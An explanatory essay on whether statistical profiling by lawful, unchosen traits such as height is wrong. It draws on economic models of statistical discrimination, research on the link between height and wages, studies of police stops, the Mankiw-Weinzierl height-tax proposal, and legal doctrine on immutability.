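# The ethics of profiling people by characteristics the law lets us use, with height as the example

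## What it means to profile people by a lawful characteristic

Profiling means treating a person a certain way because of what is statistically true of a group they belong to. Many car insurers do it when they charge young male drivers more, and employers, lenders, police officers and automated scoring systems do much the same with other groups. Discrimination law forbids decision-makers, with some exceptions, to use protected characteristics, which usually include race, sex and religion. All other characteristics are lawful characteristics, and in most places height is one of them. People do not choose their height and can do little to change it, so height is a good test of whether profiling can be wrong even where it is legal.

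*You Are Not Worth the Risk* (Scholes, 2014), a philosophical paper on hiring, starts with an employer who has fifty applications for one vacancy. Twelve candidates have suitable qualifications, experience and ambitions, but the employer can interview only five. The employer sees that two of the twelve smoke, remembers some research suggesting that non-smokers are on average more productive, and drops both as an easy way to shorten the list. The employer need not dislike smokers, and knows that a particular smoker might well outperform the average non-smoker.

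Now suppose the two candidates are short instead, and the employer remembers research about height. Scholes names height, along with smoking and neighbourhood, as something an employer may lawfully screen for. The employer's reasoning is the same, but short candidates can't change their height before the next application, whereas a smoker could, at least in principle, quit.

### Statistics, tastes and mistakes

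Economists call what this employer does statistical discrimination, which means disadvantaging someone because one of their characteristics correlates with something the decision-maker cares about. The characteristic serves as a proxy for something harder to observe. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, note that such characteristics are mostly visible physical traits, but that some, such as club membership or language, can be chosen.

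In taste-based discrimination, by contrast, the employer disadvantages people out of dislike or preference, and would continue even after learning that they were as productive as anyone else. The economist Gary Becker built the standard model of it in the 1950s. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains that the main theoretical objection to the model is that competition should eliminate the behaviour, because an employer who turns away good workers out of distaste earns less than a rival who hires them. Competition puts no such pressure on an employer whose statistics are right. Edmund Phelps, who set out the statistical theory in 1972, even suggested that what people call racism might come from "the impersonal pursuit of maximum profit" rather than from hostility (quoted in Charpentier, 2022, *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive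 models*).

An employer may also dislike nobody but have the facts wrong. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the empirical economics of discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs. A researcher who leaves out this possibility can easily mistake an error for prejudice. Someone who excludes people because of a false statistic also loses the main moral defence of the practice, which is that it works. The examples below assume true statistics because accurate profiling is harder to object to.

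A lawful characteristic can also be a proxy for one that the law forbids an employer to use. Women are on average shorter than men, so an employer who wanted few women on the staff could largely achieve this by setting a minimum height. The rule would have the same effect even if the employer did not intend it. Lawyers use the term indirect discrimination (disparate impact, in the United States) for a rule that does not mention a group but disadvantages its members more than others. A height rule can therefore violate sex discrimination law even where the law does not protect height. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, add the usual American qualification that such a rule is not illegal if the factor behind it correlates well enough with job performance.

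### Why calling it discrimination settles little

The employer who drops the two short candidates discriminates against them under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry. By that definition, an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of a trait they have, and these candidates lose an interview because they are short. The employer doesn't have to be hostile. An employer who fires a woman because he expects women her age to go on maternity leave and wants a full staff at all times discriminates by sex, even though staffing is his main concern. This is still discrimination if she soon finds a better job, because she lost this one.

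The definition has no moral term in it, and an act can satisfy it without being even pro tanto wrong. A pro tanto wrong is wrong in one respect, which is a reason against doing it, but stronger reasons may outweigh that one. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is pro tanto wrong, but still the right thing to do if a neighbour needs driving to hospital. A critic of height profiling might claim only that it is pro tanto wrong, and accept that an employer with a good enough reason may go ahead. Or the critic might claim that hardly any employer has a reason that good. People who argue about discrimination often slide from one of these positions to the other.

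The neutral definition can feel evasive because "discrimination" is an accusation in everyday speech. Some philosophers have tried to bring the definition closer to that usage by limiting which traits count. One proposal counts only socially salient traits, meaning those that shape how people treat one another across many areas of life, as race and sex do and eye colour does not. Another counts only traits that mark out historically disadvantaged groups. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that such limits can build unexamined moral judgements into the definition. Height supports his objection. Whether height is socially salient is a fair question, but anyone who decides in advance that only race, sex and similar traits can ground discrimination has rejected the short candidates' complaint without looking at what happened to them.

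### Proxies and qualifications

The employer could reply that all hiring works like this. Applicants with an engineering degree do better in engineering jobs, on average, than applicants without one. An employer who asks for the degree is relying on that correlation, and few people object.

Scholes answers that a degree is evidence about the particular applicant because it records something that person learned and did. A correlation between some feature and productivity across a group does not show what any one member has done or can do. Some requirements are not statistical at all. Nobody can practise as a lawyer without the qualification, so a firm that screens for it loses no candidate who could have done the work. A requirement for a college degree of any kind falls in between, but Scholes still counts it as direct evidence of things like literacy and persistence.

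Her distinction is harder to defend than she suggests. A degree also only makes competence probable, and some people with good engineering degrees are bad engineers. If height predicted performance as well as the degree did, the employer would learn just as much from an applicant's height. The remaining difference is that the graduate did something to get the degree while the tall applicant did nothing to get tall, which concerns merit rather than evidence.

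Height can also be a plain requirement. If workers must reach a fixed control, and the employer cannot lower it or give them a step, anyone too short to reach it cannot do the job. The disputed cases are those in which many short people could do the work and the employer does not find out which ones.

### Three ways a group statistic can pay

Scholes distinguishes three situations in which an employer gains by screening out a group.

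The most common is a difference in averages. Her example is Bryan, who is hiring for a data-entry business and expects many applicants. He has read that people who take certain drugs perform worse on average, so he requires a drug test and rejects everyone who fails or refuses it.

The averages can also be equal while one group varies more. Scholes imagines a Suburb X where three quarters of the households are well-off and raise unusually work-ready adults, while the rest are gang families whose adults are far less work-ready. The suburb's average matches that of every other suburb. An employer who hires from Suburb X is more likely to get an excellent worker, but also more likely to get a terrible one. Employers tend to be risk-averse, and a cautious one hires from elsewhere. Most residents of Suburb X are better prospects than the people who get the jobs, but they lose out because of their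 neighbours.

Or the groups may be alike and the employer may be worse at judging one of them. Scholes describes an employer who sorts résumés by college. She knows many of the colleges and can tell the good from the bad, but some applicants attended foreign colleges she has never heard of, and she puts them all in the "No" pile. She has no reason to think these graduates are worse, but she can't tell how good they are. Formal tests can have the same fault, for instance when they were designed with another group in mind, as Chambers and Echenique (2018) remark in *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination*.

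An example from Patty and Penn shows how much damage a test can do when it is less reliable for one group. Half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants are qualified. Among those who pass the employer's test, four in five men are qualified, but only three in five women are. The employer earns 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 on an unqualified one, so hiring is worthwhile only when the applicant has at least a two-thirds chance of being qualified. The employer therefore hires every man who passes and no women, even though men and women are equally likely to be qualified. This would be unlawful because sex is a protected characteristic. If the groups were tall and short applicants instead, the arithmetic would be the same, but in most places the employer could lawfully hire this way.

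### A warehouse with a height rule

For height, the most important case is a difference in averages. Suppose 1,000 people apply for warehouse work, and half of them are under 175 cm. In the taller half, 60% can do the job, compared with 50% in the shorter half. The employer can see who is tall but not who can do the job.

With no height rule, 550 of the 1,000 applicants are able, or 55%. If the employer rejects everyone under 175 cm, 500 people remain and 300 of them are able, or 60%. The rule raises the share of able applicants, but it also rejects 250 people who could have done the job, nearly half of all the able applicants, and keeps 200 people who are tall enough but can't do it.

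Say the employer needs 100 workers and draws them at random. About 55 of them will be able without the rule, and about 60 with it. Every applicant had one chance in ten of a job before the rule, but afterwards a taller applicant has one chance in five, able or not, and a shorter one has none. Five extra good workers per hundred is a real gain for a business, and it may well be the cheapest available, since putting 1,000 people through a trial shift costs money and looking at them is free. Whether that gain justifies shutting out 250 able people is a moral question.

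### How much the group counts

Real employers usually know something about an applicant besides height. Phelps's model covers the case where they have a test score as well and want the best estimate of the person's skill. In the version that Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out, the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

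The weight w is the reliability of the test, a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill, as opposed to luck and error:

w = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of error)

Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test with w = 0.7, but one belongs to a group that averages 70 and the other to a group that averages 60. The employer rates the first at 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 77 and the second at 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. To reach 77, the second applicant would have to score a little over 84.

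The employer's reasoning is statistically sound. Any high score is likely to include some good luck, and a score of 80 is further above the average in the second group than in the first, so luck probably played a larger part in an 80 from the second group. An employer who ignored the groups would make worse predictions over many hires.

The gap between the two ratings is always (1 − w) times the difference between the group averages, so it shrinks as the test gets better:

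| Reliability of the test (w) | Rating, group average 70 | Rating, group average 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no useful test) | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 74 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 79 | 78 | 1 |
| 1 (perfect test) | 80 | 80 | 0 |

In the warehouse, as in the top row, the employer has no test, so group membership decides everything. With a perfect test, group membership has no effect. On this model, employers profile to make up for information they lack, and one answer to a complaint about profiling is to find out more. But in Scholes's case the employer uses the profile to decide who gets an interview, so the short candidates never get the chance to supply the missing information.

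*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general model in which employers may also be wrong about the group averages. In this model, more information about individual workers can widen the gap in average pay between two equally skilled groups.

The formula also covers a test that is less reliable for one group. If both groups average 70 but w is 0.7 for one and 0.4 for the other, applicants who score 80 get estimates of 77 and 74, while applicants who score 60 get 63 and 66. The noisier test lowers the estimates for strong applicants in its group and raises them for weak ones. Something like this happens with the SAT, the American college admission test, which Escudé and colleagues cite as less predictive of academic ability for poorer students than for richer ones.

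Aigner and Cain did not think that any of this amounted to economic discrimination. In Phelps's model, employers pay each worker their best estimate of what that worker will produce, so each group's average pay matches its average productivity. This doesn't hold if employers are risk-averse, because they then pay less, on average, to a group they find harder to judge. Aigner and Cain are right about groups, but an applicant from the lower-scoring group whose true skill is 80, and whose score shows it, is still rated 74 because of how other people did. They accept that people of equal ability will get unequal pay, which they regard as inevitable when information is imperfect. But if profiling wrongs anyone, it presumably wrongs that applicant, and matching each group's average pay to its average productivity doesn't address the complaint.

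### Choice, desert and the law

Scholes objects that profiling degrades applicants and intrudes on their private lives, which would apply to smokers and short people alike. Many people's first reaction is to separate the two groups, because only the smokers chose the characteristic they are profiled by. Charpentier describes a principle of choice, discussed by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, on which people should not be disadvantaged because of something that does not reflect their own choices. If this principle is correct, the employer may have a defence for rejecting smokers that it lacks for rejecting short candidates.

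People don't necessarily deserve what follows from their choices. The residents of Suburb X may have chosen to live there, but it would be odd to say they therefore deserve to lose a job across town. Perhaps what matters is desert, meaning what a person merits because of something they did or can be held responsible for, and choice is only one part of it. But anyone who holds this view must still explain why an employer who needs boxes moved should give out interviews according to desert at all.

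Legal lists of protected characteristics do not follow choice very closely. Many legislatures protect religion and marital status, which people can change, but few protect height, which they can't. Either lawmakers have been responding to something other than choice, and it would be useful to know what, or short people have a grievance that lawmakers have so far missed.

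## What height predicts, and the proposal to tax it

The warehouse figures were hypothetical, but tall people do earn more than short people. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl 2009) collects three estimates of the gap. Timothy Judge and Daniel Cable reported in 2004 that someone 72 inches tall could expect to earn $5,525 a year more than someone 65 inches tall, or nearly $800 an inch, in 2002 dollars and after controlling for sex, weight and age. In the same year Nicola Persico, Andrew Postlewaite and Dan Silverman found that among white American men each extra inch went with 1.8% higher wages. In 2008 Anne Case and Christina Paxson put the figure at 1% to 2% an inch for both men and women. An employer could easily come across research like this. For height, Scholes refers her readers to a 2010 paper by Schick and Steckel.

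Mankiw and Weinzierl also made their own estimate from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed a large sample of Americans since they were young. They calculated hourly pay for the 1,738 white men who were between 32 and 39 in 1996 and worked at least 1,000 hours that year. Men over 72 inches averaged $17.28 an hour and men under 70 inches averaged $14.84, a difference of 16%, or just over 2% an inch.

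Height is a poor guide to any particular man's wage, although its correlation with wages is consistent and Mankiw and Weinzierl call it strong. Based on their wage table, a randomly chosen tall man is in a higher wage band than a randomly chosen short man 53% of the time and in a lower one 39% of the time; otherwise, they are in the same band. Whether a man is short, medium or tall accounts for less than 1% of the variation in wages. Most of the difference is at the extremes of the wage range. Among short men, 33% earned under $10 an hour and 8% earned $27 or more, compared with 24% and 13% of tall men.

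Suppose an employer considered workers qualified if they earned at least $10 an hour. About 76% of the tall men and 67% of the short men would qualify, a gap close to the one in the warehouse. If the employer refused all 533 short men, he would turn away 355 who qualified.

The sample includes only men who had substantial work, so it would leave out any short men whom employers had kept out of work altogether. The wage figures are therefore much weaker evidence about who gets hired than about what short workers earn.

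### Why taller people earn more

The simplest explanation for the wage gap is that employers prefer tall people. If that preference were the only cause, the gap would not be evidence that tall people work better. An employer who screened out short applicants because of the gap would be treating other employers' prejudice as a fact about the applicants. But if customers buy more from tall salespeople out of prejudice, height does predict sales.

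Persico and colleagues trace the gap to adolescence instead. They found that most of short adults' wage disadvantage came from having been short at 16. Each extra inch at that age was associated with about 2.6% higher adult wages, and the effect remained strong after they controlled for family background and height at younger ages. They also looked at teenagers' activities, and concluded that short teenagers may miss out on social experience that helps build self-esteem and other qualities employers later reward.

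On this account, teenage height predicts earnings better than the adult height an employer sees. If two applicants are both 72 inches tall, but one reached that height at 16 and the other was short throughout school, Persico and colleagues would expect the first to earn more. The employer can't tell by looking which applicant grew early.

Case and Paxson think the gap mostly reflects cognitive ability. Height correlates with scores on cognitive tests as early as age three, before school or employers could have had much effect. When they added measures of cognitive ability to their wage regressions, the height premium fell substantially. They argue that nutrition and care before birth and in early childhood affect both the body and the brain, so children who get a good start tend to grow taller and do better on tests.

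If Case and Paxson are right, height does predict ability, but it often adds little to what an employer already knows. An employer who knows nothing else about the applicants learns a little from their heights, but one who has seen a good test of ability learns much less, for the same reason that the group average got less weight in Phelps's formula as the test improved. The employer in Scholes's example had already picked out twelve applicants with suitable qualifications and experience, which presumably covered most of what their heights could have indicated.

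The two accounts conflict on whether height at 16 explains adult wages better than adult height does. Persico and colleagues found that it does, while Case and Paxson found that it is no better. Mankiw and Weinzierl call both studies careful and do not choose between them. Both accounts could be partly right, and prejudice could also explain some of the gap.

The same uncertainty affects other things that height predicts. Patrik Magnusson and colleagues followed about 1.3 million Swedish men from the age of 18, and found that an extra 5 cm of height went with a 9% lower risk of suicide. A life insurer could use that figure to set prices without knowing why it holds. The link may reflect hardship in childhood, or the way people treat short men as adults. If it reflects how they are treated as adults, the insurer would be charging short men more because other people had treated them badly.

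### How far people control their height

Height is immutable in both senses of the word, because people don't choose it and can do little to change it. Among people who grew up well fed, genes account for most of the differences in height, and nutrition, illness and care in childhood account for much of the rest. Average heights rose much faster in the twentieth century than genes could have changed, so living conditions can cause large differences between generations even where genes explain most of the variation within one.

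A society therefore has some control over its members' height, although they have hardly any themselves. Mankiw and Weinzierl note that Case and Paxson's findings would support public spending on early childhood, which might narrow the earnings gap by addressing its cause. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that a height tax would give parents a reason to raise their children in less healthy conditions. Even then, the parents would be making the decision, not the children whose height it affected.

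If poor nutrition stunts some children and also holds back their learning, a height rule in hiring adds to a disadvantage that began before they could choose anything. The rule can still be accurate, because on Case and Paxson's account early deprivation is part of why height predicts anything. Height therefore also reflects the family a person was born into, which an employer might be embarrassed to ask about directly.

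Height also varies with sex and, to some extent, with ancestry and age. Mankiw and Weinzierl therefore studied only white men in a narrow age range. They point out that in a sample with both sexes, a height tax would partly be a tax on men, who on average are taller and earn more. Employers and police officers deal with a mixed population, so when they select by height they can also be selecting by ancestry and sex.

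### Height, race and police stops

Most research on the advantages of being tall concerns white men. Neil Hester and Kurt Gray, psychologists at the University of North Carolina, published three studies in 2018 on whether Black men get the same advantages from height. They began with New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police officers stopped people on the street and often searched them, until a judge ruled against it in 2013. Hester told The Daily Tar Heel (2018) that they used more than a million stops from 2006 to 2013 in which the person had shown photo identification, so that the height came from a document rather than an officer's guess.

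According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), police stopped 5.3 Black men for every white man among non-Hispanic men who were 5 feet 10 inches tall, and 6.2 among those who were 6 feet 4. Pacific Standard's *The Problem With Being Tall, Male, and Black* reported a ratio of 4.5 among short men. The disparity was large at every height, and over a third larger among very tall men than among short ones.

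These ratios come from records of police stops, so they do not show how likely an officer was to stop a tall man of either race. They also depend on how many Black and white men of each height were on the streets. But if height had made no difference to how officers treated the two groups, and the groups were similar in height, the ratio should have been roughly the same at every height.

Hester and Gray then tested the idea in an experiment, asking people to rate pictures of Black and white men for threat, competence and other traits. (Pacific Standard reports 318 participants and pictures of 16 men, while the Inquirer reports 400 participants.) Participants rated taller Black men as more threatening than shorter Black men, but height made no such difference for white men. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the stop records because the researchers controlled what people saw.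 But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and police officers on patrol may react differently.

Pacific Standard's article says the research suggests that only white men benefit from being tall. That claim goes further than the data on police stops and threat ratings, neither of which measures pay. A tall Black man might earn more than a short one and still attract more attention from the police.

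*Black and Hispanic Men Perceived to Be Large Are at Increased Risk*, a larger analysis of the same programme, had similar results to Hester and Gray's. It covers over three million cases and uses the officers' assessments of the suspects' size. Officers were most likely to frisk or search tall and heavy Black and Hispanic men. They used force more often on big suspects in general, and at every size they used it more often on Black and Hispanic men than on white men.

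Officers may misjudge a man's size. Pacific Standard's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Big, Scary Black Man* describes research by the psychologist John Paul Wilson and colleagues, who used photographs of 45 white and 45 Black high school football players. College teams were recruiting the players, so their heights and weights were public and the researchers could compare people's impressions with the players' actual sizes. They found a systematic bias towards seeing Black men as more physically formidable than they were, and people who made this mistake were more inclined to support the use of force. An officer who believes he is responding to a man's size may therefore be responding to his race.

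An instruction to watch tall men more closely could fall hardest on Black men without mentioning race. This could happen even if Black and white men were equally tall, because officers might see more danger in the same height when the man is Black. A court or a critic can use a table of heights to work out how a minimum height for a job affects women. The table would not reveal the unequal effect on Black men, because that effect would come from how officers apply the instruction.

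### A tax on tall people

Employers and police officers use height against individuals for their own purposes. Mankiw and Weinzierl consider a government that uses it to help people who earn less. They ask what that government should do about the earnings gap if it is utilitarian, meaning that it chooses the policy that produces the greatest total well-being.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that a utilitarian government that knew everyone's ability to earn would therefore move money from the more able to the less able until all had the same income after tax. Real governments can observe only income, which depends on both ability and effort. If they tax high incomes very heavily, an able person can work less and pay the same tax as a less able one. William Vickrey and James Mirrlees built the modern theory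 of income tax around this problem. In their theory, the government redistributes until the loss from reduced effort outweighs the gain.

The government can do better if it can also observe a characteristic that correlates with ability and that people can't change to avoid tax. Economists call such a characteristic a tag, and height qualifies. An able tall man can hide his ability by working fewer hours, but he can't make himself shorter. The government can therefore take a fixed sum from tall people as a group and give it to short people as a group without reducing what anyone gains from an extra hour's work. It still needs an ordinary income tax within each group, because it can't tell the able from the less able.

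To find out how large the tax should be, Mankiw and Weinzierl gave everyone in their model the same utility function:

utility = (C^(1 − γ) − 1) ÷ (1 − γ) − (α ÷ σ) × L^σ

C is how much a person consumes and L is how much they work. γ sets how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. At the paper's value of 1.5, someone who consumes twice as much as another person gets only about 35% as much benefit from one more dollar. σ sets how readily people change their hours when the reward for work changes. At the paper's value of 3, a 10% rise in that reward leads to about 5% more work if consumption stays the same. The paper sets α at 2.55 so that people in the model work about as much as the men in the survey, who worked roughly 42% of their available hours.

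The government then maximises total utility. It must pay for every subsidy out of tax, and it must leave each person better off working as intended than imitating someone else of the same height. At the best policy, raising utility costs the same in every height group, since otherwise the government could gain by moving money to the group where it was cheaper. In this model the cost of slightly raising one person's utility is proportional to C^γ, so the average of C^γ has to be equal across the groups. If γ were 1, short, medium and tall people would have exactly the same average consumption. At 1.5 they come very close, as the results show:

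| | Short (69 inches or less) | Medium (70 to 72) | Tall (73 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income before tax | $36,693 | $43,032 | $44,489 |
| Average consumption | $41,603 | $41,407 | $41,319 |
| Tax on an income of $50,000 | $1,411 | $5,444 | $5,976 |
| Average transfer if tax ignores height | receives 5.7% of income | pays 1.6% | pays 3.2% |
| Average transfer with the height tax | receives 13.4% of income | pays 3.8% | pays 7.1% |

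Mankiw and Weinzierl's headline figure comes from the third row, where a tall man earning $50,000 a year pays about $4,500 more tax than a short man with the same income. Nearly all of that difference arises between 69 and 70 inches, where the tax rises by $4,033, because the model has only three height groups. Narrower groups would make the steps smaller, but the survey had too few men to estimate more groups reliably.

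An ordinary progressive tax already moves money from tall people to short people, because tall people earn more. The height tax more than doubles that transfer. It also moves money between people whose height is a poor guide to their ability. If a tall man and a short man can both earn about $10.91 an hour, the tall one works slightly more under the optimal policy, earns $712 a year more before tax, and has $3,240 less to spend. Mankiw and Weinzierl acknowledge that the tax takes from some low-skilled tall people to give to some high-skilled short ones, but they consider it worthwhile because it redistributes in the right direction on average.

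The total gain is modest, at an estimated 0.19% of national income, or about $24 billion a year for the United States in 2008. The transfer to short men stayed between 12.8% and 14% of their average income when γ varied between 0.75 and 3.5. It was more sensitive to how readily people change their hours, rising to nearly 32% with a very responsive workforce, because income tax then does more damage and the government relies more on height.

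The argument for taxing height hardly depends on why taller people earn more. A government that wants to tax earning power needs only a stable correlation between height and earnings, even if prejudice causes the entire gap. An employer who wants good workers, however, needs height to predict good work, and the wage studies do not establish that it does.

### Accept the tax or doubt the theory

The height tax follows from a well-established correlation and the standard theory. Mankiw and Weinzierl expect most people to laugh at the proposal or recoil from it, but they argue that anyone who rejects the tax has to find something wrong with the theory.

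Better studies could show how accurately height predicts earnings or job performance, and perhaps why, but they would not help with this choice. Someone who thinks it unfair to tax a man for being tall can accept the figure of 2% an inch, and would probably still object if it were 4%. Likewise, an employer who proves that its statistics about height are accurate has not answered short applicants who object to the use of even accurate ones.

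One objection to a height tax is that it would lead to others, and that governments would start to collect and tax all sorts of personal facts. Mankiw and Weinzierl reply that tax systems already take account of children, marriage and disability, and that height is much the same. But children and disabilities usually cost money, so they affect what a person with a given income can afford. Being short has no comparable cost, and the government would use height only as evidence about something else. Mankiw and Weinzierl leave race and sex out of the discussion because of the history of discrimination, but they also suggest that a person's genes might one day be the ideal tag, which will not reassure a reader worried about where height taxes would lead.

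Another objection appeals to horizontal equity, the principle that a tax system should treat equals equally. A tall man could reasonably ask why he should pay more than a short man with the same earning capacity just because tall men are more likely to earn more. The economist Louis Kaplow has asked in reply why society should give up large gains for its average member to preserve equal treatment within an arbitrarily defined group. But people with equal earning capacity are hardly an arbitrary group, since earning capacity is what the government is trying to tax. If it could see that the two men were equally able, it would have no reason to tax them differently. The tall man is taxed more because the government can't observe earning capacity directly, much as the applicant with a true skill of 80 was rated at 74 because the employer couldn't observe skill directly.

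Libertarians can reject the tax more easily, because they reject all redistributive taxation. Their objection applies equally to an ordinary progressive income tax. It also gives them no reason to object to an employer's height rule, if they think employers may hire whom they like. Someone who dislikes the height tax because it judges people by group averages should find the employer's rule at least as troubling. It relies on the same kind of inference, and the people it disadvantages already earn less on average.

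Perhaps people object to a height tax because somebody has to lose. Mankiw and Weinzierl think most people would accept one that left nobody worse off, and they calculated the best such tax. It would charge men of medium height about $4 a year and pay short and tall men between $2 and $3 each. So almost all of the gain from taxing height has to come at tall men's expense.

Weinzierl (2012), in *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?*, tried to explain why governments do not tax height while keeping most of the standard theory. He added a second principle, Equal Sacrifice, which John Stuart Mill had defended in the nineteenth century. It requires taxes to reduce everyone's well-being by the same amount. A height tax violates this principle because a tall man gives up more than a short man of the same ability. In the model, the government weighs that violation against the utilitarian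 gain. With realistic American data and a suitable balance between the two principles, it rejects taxes based on height, sex or race, but still supports blind people and redistributes through a progressive income tax.

Using blindness to set taxes violates Equal Sacrifice less than using height does, because blindness predicts earning ability much more strongly and so fewer people are misjudged. In the standard theory, even a weak tag is worth using if people can't change it and officials can easily check it. In Weinzierl's version, a tag is less morally objectionable the more accurate it is, and a large enough gain could outweigh the wrong done to a tall man whose ability is misjudged. This implies that a height tax would be much less objectionable if height predicted ability almost perfectly. Some people would accept that. Others would still object to being taxed for a body they did not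 choose, and Equal Sacrifice does not account for their objection.

In *The promise of positive optimal taxation*, Weinzierl (2014) reports a survey of the public in which most respondents rejected what utilitarianism implies for several prominent features of tax policy, and preferred policies based at least partly on Equal Sacrifice. Few people seem to hold only one principle. In a later survey, Weinzierl found that nearly two-thirds of respondents agreed to some extent with both the conventional reasoning about who should pay and a rival principle, that people should pay according to the benefit they get from the state. Someone with mixed views can reject the height tax and still think that total well-being matters. But Equal Sacrifice concerns what a state may demand from its taxpayers, so it does not apply to an employer who turns away a short applicant.

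## The argument that profiling is wrong when the characteristic is unchosen

The choice principle, which Lippert-Rasmussen discussed in 2007, is that people should not suffer a disadvantage because of something that does not reflect their choices. It seems to give an employer a better defence for rejecting smokers than for rejecting short people.

The principle draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is bad for people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Thomsen (2011), in *But some groups are more equal than others*, illustrates its appeal with the example of job qualifications. Most people think it fair to refuse someone a job for lacking technical training, partly because they could have taken the classes, or still could.

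Smoking is not a clear example of a chosen characteristic, though, because many smokers started as teenagers and have tried several times to stop. *Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015), a legal article on the role of choice in American discrimination law, cites psychological research showing that observers tend to overestimate how much control someone had once they blame that person. An employer who disapproves of smoking will probably make this mistake about smokers. Lawmakers don't always share the employer's view. Kentucky forbids employers to discriminate against smokers but does not list height, so an employer there may reject applicants for being short but not for smoking.

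The choice principle is only the claim that disadvantaging people for unchosen characteristics is wrong. People who use it to defend rejecting smokers also rely on the converse, that profiling is acceptable when the characteristic was chosen, but either claim could be true without the other.

### What "unchosen" can mean

Lawyers usually discuss choice under the heading of immutability, a word they use for at least four different things. A person may never have chosen the characteristic, or may be unable to change it now. Changing it may be possible but very burdensome. Or it may be unreasonable to ask anyone to change it, even if doing so would be easy.

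Thomsen separates responsibility for acquiring a characteristic from the ability to change it, using examples developed from the work of the philosopher Bert Heinrichs. A man who drives recklessly, crashes and is left with an incurable disability is responsible for a condition he can't change. A woman who was disabled in an accident that was not her fault, but who could be cured whenever she liked, can change a condition she is not responsible for acquiring. A criminal record is like the reckless driver's disability, because most people who have one did something to get it and few can get rid of it.

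Whether someone is responsible for acquiring a characteristic depends on how they acquired it, and two people can acquire the same disability in quite different ways. A legislature that cared only about this kind of responsibility could not write a list of protected characteristics, because for almost any characteristic on the list, some people could be responsible for having acquired it and others not. Height is a simpler case than disability, since hardly anyone is responsible for being short.

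### Immutability in American law

Immutability entered American constitutional law through *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a U.S. Supreme Court case about what was in effect a profile. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, wanted housing and medical benefits for her husband, Joseph. A serviceman received these benefits for his wife automatically, but a servicewoman had to prove that she provided more than half of her husband's support. Frontiero couldn't, because Joseph's veterans' benefits of $205 a month covered most of his living expenses of about $354.

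Congress had used sex as a proxy for financial dependence. The lower court had supposed that Congress did this to save on administration. Husbands usually supported their wives, and about 99% of service members were men, so it was cheaper to presume that every wife was dependent than to check.

Eight of the nine justices voted for the Frontieros, but only four joined the opinion that brought in immutability. In that opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that sex, like race and national origin, is "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the ...", and that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility. The idea about responsibility came from *Weber v. Aetna*, decided the year before, in which the Court sided with children who had lost out on their dead father's workers' compensation benefits because they were born outside marriage.

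Brennan did not think immutability was enough, and added that sex, unlike intelligence or physical disability, often has no bearing on what a person can do. People do not choose their intelligence either, yet he put it in a different category from sex. A judge who followed this reasoning would ask what height had to do with a job, as well as whether people choose it.

As Clarke explains, the Court has never treated immutability as either necessary or sufficient for special protection. In 1976 it upheld a law that made police officers retire at 50, although people can't choose their age. A year later it treated laws that disadvantage non-citizens as suspect, although some non-citizens can become citizens.

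Other courts relied on immutability more heavily, often to refuse protection. Some let employers forbid long hair on men but not on women, because hair length can change. In the 1980s and 1990s, most courts that considered laws disadvantaging gay people upheld them, partly because they saw homosexuality as behaviour and so not immutable.

Judge William Norris rejected that reasoning in 1989, in the case of a soldier the Army refused to re-enlist because he was gay. Norris considered a trait immutable if it was so central to a person's identity that the government should not penalise anyone for refusing to change it. He remarked that racial discrimination would not become constitutional if scientists found an easy, cheap and painless way to change skin colour. Many courts adopted his definition in later cases on same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court called sexual orientation immutable in its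 2015 marriage decision but did not define the word.

### Unchosen characteristics that many people accept

In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen gives examples of profiling that many people do not mind, even though the characteristic is unchosen. Insurers charge young men more because they are more likely to drive dangerously. Governments use age as a rough sign of whether someone is competent to vote or responsible enough to drive.

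The insurance example is the weakest of these because many people do not accept the practice. EU law has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums since December 2012. A defender of the choice principle can say that careful young men are right to complain.

Voting ages are a harder counterexample to dismiss. Nobody chooses their age, and some 16-year-olds would vote more thoughtfully than many adults. A government that excludes all 16-year-olds because most are less competent is profiling them, yet few people think it wrongs them. One explanation is that everyone is 16 at some point, so a voting age treats people in much the same way over a lifetime, whereas a height rule keeps excluding the same people.

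The defender might answer that voting ages are pro tanto wrong, but that the need for a simple rule outweighs the wrong. Thomsen considers a similar reply and is undecided about it. Someone who commits an outweighed wrong usually still owes the wronged person something. For example, someone who breaks a promise to a friend to drive a neighbour to hospital still owes the friend an explanation, and perhaps an apology. Election officials don't seem to owe mature 16-year-olds an apology for the voting age. This is only an intuition, and campaigners for votes at 16 may not share it, but it suggests that some profiling by unchosen characteristics is not wrong at all.

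Thomsen takes two further examples from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, but they are weaker objections than they seem. A baseball team may prefer a left-handed pitcher because of the batters it is about to face, and a school may prefer a teacher without a foreign accent because the pupils will understand more. People have little control over their handedness or accent. But the team needs someone who throws with the left hand, and is not relying on statistics about left-handed people. The right-handed pitcher is in the same position as the applicant who cannot reach a fixed control. A defender could limit the choice principle to profiling, and these two examples would no longer count against it, though the voting age still would.

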